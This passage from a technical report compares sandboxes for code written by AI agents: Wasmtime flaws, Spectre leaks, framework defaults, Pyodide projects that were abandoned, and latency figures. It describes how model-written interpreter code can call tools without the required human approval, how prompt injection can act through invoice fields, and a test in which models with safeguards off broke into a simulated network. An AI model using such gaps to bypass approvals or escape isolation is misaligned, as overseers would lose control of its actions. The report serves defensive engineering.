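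| Advisory | Fixed in Wasmtime versions |
|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion through WASI | 24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4, 41.0.4, 42.0.0 |
| The 12 advisories of 9 April | 24.0.7, 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| High-severity flaw, 21 May | 24.0.9, 36.0.10, 44.0.2, 45.0.0 |
| Escape from permitted directories | 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3, 47.0.4 |

A mathematical proof about a sandbox may no longer hold after the software changes, as one of the critical flaws from April shows. Researchers had formally verified the rules that Wasmtime's main compiler uses to choose machine instructions, but nobody had updated their model when the rules changed in version 32. Once the developers updated it, the verification detected the bug.

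The developers found 11 of the 12 April flaws with tools based on language models. Over three weeks, groups of AI agents searched the most sensitive code and confirmed each suspected flaw by reproducing it. They found nothing new after the second week. The tools may have reached their limits by then, since further serious flaws were discovered in the following months.

Attackers can use models in the same way, and a model may also write the code that runs inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, solved a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The model writing the sandboxed code may therefore now be skilled at finding flaws.

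Some leaks don't require a bug in the sandbox's code. Spectre attacks exploit the way processors guess which instructions will come next, and infer secret data from small timing differences. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen demonstrated a leak between two isolates they controlled in the same process, at up to 12 bits a second. At that rate, a 32-character password would take about 21 seconds to leak.

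Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack with the hardware keys, V8's newer memory protection and better detection of suspicious programs. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years. Schwarzl and Pedersen do not consider these measures a complete solution to Spectre. Wasmtime has only basic protections against such attacks, and gVisor relies on the host's kernel and hardware to stop them. Whichever barrier is used, it helps to keep valuable secrets in a separate process from untrusted code, or preferably on a separate machine.

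Developers also have to install fixes quickly, because a public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Cloudflare says it usually deploys V8 security fixes within 24 hours. A company that builds Wasmtime into its own agent has to watch for advisories and update the runtime itself.

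## What developers adopted and why

An agent built with Deep Agents, a LangChain package for longer jobs, can't run code until the developer provides an environment to run it in. A smolagents `CodeAgent` runs the model's Python in the framework's own process unless the developer sets up isolation. Both frameworks' makers advise isolating untrusted code.

### Defaults in late 2026

In Deep Agents, a backend supplies the agent's files and sometimes a place to run commands. According to LangChain's *Sandboxes*, the agent gets an `execute` tool for shell commands when the developer configures a sandbox backend. LangChain gives examples for its own hosted service and five outside suppliers: Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. The developer can instead choose LangChain's *LocalShellBackend*, which runs commands directly on the host "without any sandboxing". It requires no supplier account,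 so it is probably the quickest way to get a demo working.

In smolagents 1.26.0, the `executor_type` setting controls where code runs, and Hugging Face's *Agents* lists its default as `"local"`. The alternatives are Docker and the hosted services Blaxel, E2B and Modal. Switching takes one argument in the code, but Hugging Face's instructions for E2B also include opening an account and installing an extra package.

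Hugging Face has changed its advice about the local executor more than it has changed the default. When it announced version 1.21.0, it warned that the executor was "not fully isolated" and recommended a remote one for untrusted code. Yet on the reference page for 1.25.0, it still called the local executor "suitable for running untrusted code". On the page for 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced that phrase with a statement that the executor is not a security sandbox.

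The default code tool in StirrupJS, a framework from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, also runs shell commands on the developer's machine, in a temporary directory, according to the company's *Code Execution*. Developers can choose Docker or E2B instead. Starting in a temporary directory does not by itself stop a command from reading files elsewhere.

| Framework | Default | Where model-written code runs | What the developer can change |
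|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain data-table agents | Stop with an error | The framework's process, once allowed | Turn on `allow_dangerous_code` |
| LangChain Deep Agents | No code execution | Wherever the developer chooses | Add a sandbox, a small interpreter or the local shell |
| smolagents `CodeAgent` | Runs Python | The framework's process, in a restricted interpreter | Set `executor_type` to Docker or a hosted service |
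| smolagents `ToolCallingAgent` | Structured calls only | Nowhere, unless a tool runs code | Use `CodeAgent` instead |
| StirrupJS code tool | Runs shell commands | The developer's machine | Choose Docker or E2B |

Strands Agents, a framework from Amazon, runs the agent on the developer's own server and sends only commands, code and file operations to a sandbox, so the framework's passwords stay outside the sandbox.

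### Two projects that abandoned Pyodide

Willison's 2023 experiment, which ran Pyodide inside Deno, became the model for at least one product. In *MCP Run Python* (April 2025), Willison noted that Pydantic was using the same technique in an MCP server for model-written Python. LangChain launched its own version, LangChain Sandbox, the same year and advertised in its announcement that developers needed neither Docker nor remote execution.

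Both companies retired their projects in January 2026. LangChain archived LangChain Sandbox on 14 January and advised against using it in production. The company now recommends running code through "sandbox APIs or LLM provider APIs". These generally run code remotely, which LangChain Sandbox had let developers avoid.

LangChain gave no reason for the decision in its notice, but the package had obvious drawbacks. LangChain warned that each run would start with a delay of a few seconds, and users couldn't retrieve files that the code had written. In LangChain's example, creating and printing a list of three numbers took 2.86 seconds. Reading one of those numbers back from a saved session took another 2.70 seconds, so saving the session hardly reduced the wait.

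Pydantic archived its server, *MCP Run Python*, on 30 January, saying there is "no safe way to run Python within pyodide safely with reasonable latency". Python code in Pyodide can run JavaScript in the surrounding Deno runtime, so it can reach any file that the runtime can and change how the runtime handles later programs. Deno also has no good way to stop the code from using up the machine's memory. Pydantic doesn't blame Pyodide or Deno, since neither was meant to sandbox untrusted code.

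Pydantic had an interest in this conclusion because it was promoting Monty as the replacement in the same notice. But Cyera's researchers found similar gaps in seven other products built on Pyodide, and OSV's public advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026), later confirmed the problem in Pydantic's server. It reports that every version through 0.0.22 lacks isolation between Pyodide and the host's JavaScript. There is no patch, and the advisory tells users to stop using the package.

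The words "with reasonable latency" matter in Pydantic's claim because a developer could start a new Deno process for each user, in a container with a memory limit. A malicious program could then tamper only with its own user's session, but every new user would wait for Pyodide to load. That wait may be acceptable for an analyst who works in one session all afternoon, but it is much worse for a service that runs one short program for each of thousands of visitors.

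Hugging Face may have reached a similar view. Smolagents 1.25.0 offered an executor that used Pyodide and Deno, which Hugging Face said provided strong isolation. Hugging Face no longer lists the executor for 1.26.0 and gives no reason on the reference page.

### LangChain's second attempt with WebAssembly

LangChain kept using WebAssembly, and in May 2026 it introduced a small interpreter for Deep Agents based on QuickJS, a JavaScript engine written in C. With Pyodide in Deno, Python code could reach the JavaScript host. In the new design, the JavaScript engine runs inside the WebAssembly module, and the model's program starts without access to files, the network or a clock.

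*Give Your Agents an Interpreter* (Lovell, 2026) places an interpreter between ordinary tool calls and a full sandbox. Tool calls are awkward when most results only feed the next step, while sandboxes are harder to set up and run in large numbers. Lovell's later post, *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (2026), argues, much as Pydantic does, for starting with no access and adding it where needed.

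The interpreter packages were still experimental at the end of June. LangChain describes the interpreter as "not a full production sandbox backend" and recommends separate worker processes or containers if hostile users share the system. By default, the model's programs can't call the agent's ordinary tools from inside the interpreter, so the developer has to list each tool they may use.

Developers could easily miss that listing a tool for the interpreter can let the model's code run it without a required approval. Deep Agents can pause for a person's approval before a tool runs, but LangChain does not currently enforce this for calls made from interpreter code. If the company requires the clerk's approval for `send_email` but also lists the tool for the interpreter, the model's program could send all 40 reminders, or more harmful emails, without that approval. An optional file feature bypasses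 approvals and file permissions in the same way.

LangChain doesn't check tool calls from the interpreter, but it could do so while still using WebAssembly, because every call passes through the host. A host can check calls this way with Monty. Until LangChain adds such a check, the developer can put one inside `send_email` or leave that function off the list of tools the interpreter can call.

Lovell also cites Meta's "rule of two". Until someone solves prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of these: access sensitive data, read untrusted content, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent does all three, wherever its code runs. Dropping the note field from the output of `get_invoices` would remove most of the untrusted text, but customers also choose the names on their invoices.

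### How long a sandbox takes

The best-known speed comparison comes from Pydantic, which makes Monty and took the measurements itself. In the headline test, getting a new sandbox and running ten commands took 1.2 milliseconds with Monty, about 200 with Python in Wasmtime, 900 with local Docker, 1,900 with a hosted sandbox and 2,700 with Pyodide in Deno.

The headline figures combine the time for a new sandbox with the time for running commands, and the two grow differently. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives them separately, so we can estimate the delay for an agent that runs 50 snippets. The fourth column below multiplies the time for a new sandbox by 50. The last column adds the time for one new sandbox to five times the time for ten commands.

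| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | 50 snippets, new sandbox each time | 50 snippets, one sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, local | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.04 s | 0.003 s |
| Monty, commercial server | 1.7 ms | 4.9 ms | 0.09 s | 0.03 s |
| Python in Wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | 0.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Docker, local | 195 ms | 700 ms | 9.8 s | 3.7 s |
| Daytona, hosted | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 75 s | 3.5 s |
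| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 135 s | 2.9 s |

Reusing the sandbox makes the three slowest options almost equally fast. Pyodide goes from the slowest to slightly faster than the other two, because almost all of its delay comes from loading. Wasmtime is no faster with reuse in this test, because the Python build Pydantic used runs one program and then exits.

The last column is a rough estimate. Of the tested setups, only the two Monty versions kept variables between commands, so for the others Pydantic reran all the earlier commands each time. This repeated work would grow faster than the estimate allows if 50 commands depended on one another, but 50 unrelated snippets would need no reruns.

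Pydantic's test setup also favours Monty somewhat. Monty's time assumes the application has already started a pool of workers, while the others start from nothing. Including the time to create the pool, Monty takes about 5 milliseconds, which is still much faster than the others. The Docker test starts a new copy of Python for every command, but smolagents' Docker executor keeps a Jupyter kernel (a Python process that waits for more code) running inside the container. Pydantic also ran the Docker test on a Mac, where Docker needs a virtual machine, so Docker may well be faster on a Linux server.

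Startup times for hosted services vary too. Daytona advertises that it creates sandboxes in under 90 milliseconds, but Pydantic could not reproduce this with the default settings in Daytona's European region. In a second test from cloud servers, creating the sandbox took between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, and running the first command took about as long. Pydantic attributes at most 0.2 seconds of the original 1.5 seconds to the network. Hugging Face states that Blaxel's virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the time to run anything. The Pyodide figure seems reliable because LangChain's examples took almost exactly as long.

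The model usually takes longer than any of these sandboxes. In Navid's expenses test, four requests to Claude took about 35 seconds, or almost nine seconds each. At that speed, an agent that writes 50 snippets one after another would spend more than seven minutes waiting for the model. Creating a new Daytona sandbox for every snippet would add about a sixth to that time, while reusing one sandbox would add less than 1%.

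Speed is therefore a weak reason to avoid Docker or a hosted sandbox for one long job, if the developer reuses the same container or sandbox. It is a much better reason when an application runs one short program for each of many users, because they would notice an extra 1.5 seconds on a quick answer. Monty also saves memory in that case, because each worker starts at about 2 megabytes and one machine can run hundreds.

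### Packages, files and suppliers

An agent that needs pandas can't use Monty, however fast it is. Pydantic's comparison also covers packages, installation and file access, and what an attacker who escapes would reach:

| Option | Python packages | Set-up | File access | An escape reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain `exec` | Any | None | Everything the process can access | No barrier to escape |
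| Monty, local | None from third parties | One package, about 4.5 MB | Directories the developer supplies | A worker process on the host |
| Python in Wasmtime | Pure Python; others need a special build | A package, plus a Python build of about 54 MB | Directories the developer supplies | The application's process |
| Docker, local | Any | The Docker service and a 50 MB image | Directories the developer supplies | The host |
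| Hosted sandbox | Any | An account, a token and a network connection | Upload and download | The supplier's machine |
| Pyodide in Deno | Almost all | About 62 MB in total | An imitation file system | The Deno process on the host |

The main difficulty with running Python in Wasmtime is packages partly written in C, such as pandas. The developer also can't use network sockets or threads, or run other programs, and has to maintain the Python build. Docker avoids these problems, but a library such as smolagents can't install Docker for its users the way it installs a Python package. This probably helps explain why frameworks still run code locally by default. A new user can install one package and see an agent work, without first setting up Docker or giving a provider payment details.

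Hosted sandboxes offer full Python and keep an escaped program away from the company's own machines, but the code and its data leave the company's network, which some procurement rules forbid. For the invoice agent, a code action keeps the 400 invoices out of the model's prompt, but a program in a hosted sandbox has to receive the invoices to filter them, so the sandbox supplier would hold the customer records instead. Using the model provider's own sandbox would at least avoid adding a second supplier.

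Hosted sandboxes also cost money until someone shuts them down. By default, LangChain gives each conversation its own sandbox and reuses it for later messages. It recommends a time limit on idle sandboxes, and its examples set this to an hour. A company can start fewer sandboxes by sharing one between conversations, but files and installed packages then remain from one conversation to the next, so one user's program could read what another user's program left behind.

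Debugging is harder to measure. Lovell, who is promoting the interpreter, acknowledges that an agent making one call at a time is "straightforward to debug and evaluate". When the agent writes a program instead, the developer needs a log of the calls made inside it, and if the program runs in a temporary sandbox, they also have to save the files before the sandbox disappears. Lovell argues that a small interpreter is more predictable than a full sandbox, where a model can do the same job in many ways, which makes it harder to test. That is plausible, but Lovell gives no measurements.

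### From defaults to actual use

Documentation shows what framework makers offer, which may differ a good deal from what developers run. Some defaults, such as the local executor in smolagents, are too lax for an application that reads text from outsiders. Developers can also loosen a cautious default as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

By default, Hugging Face's smolagents lets the model's program import only 11 standard modules, for purposes such as mathematics and dates. A lesson in Hugging Face's own agents course, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups, adds pandas, numpy and four other modules to the permitted list without a warning. Williams (2025) examines this lesson in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security company NCC Group. Williams thinks the course authors added the modules to save time and keep the example simple, instead of writing a specific tool for each task.

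Several of these modules can read and write files. In Williams's tests, a model with the lesson's settings could do both on the host, though not every time. Williams recommends keeping the short list of imports, writing narrow tools for everything else, and using Docker or E2B in production. A developer who follows this advice would have to write the same kind of functions that Monty requires.

The course's sign-ups show how many people may have seen the example, but not how many used it in a product. Liu and colleagues tested working apps and found that hardly any had a protective design. But their work predates Monty, smolagents and both of LangChain's newer options, so it can't show how many developers have since moved model-written code out of the framework's process.
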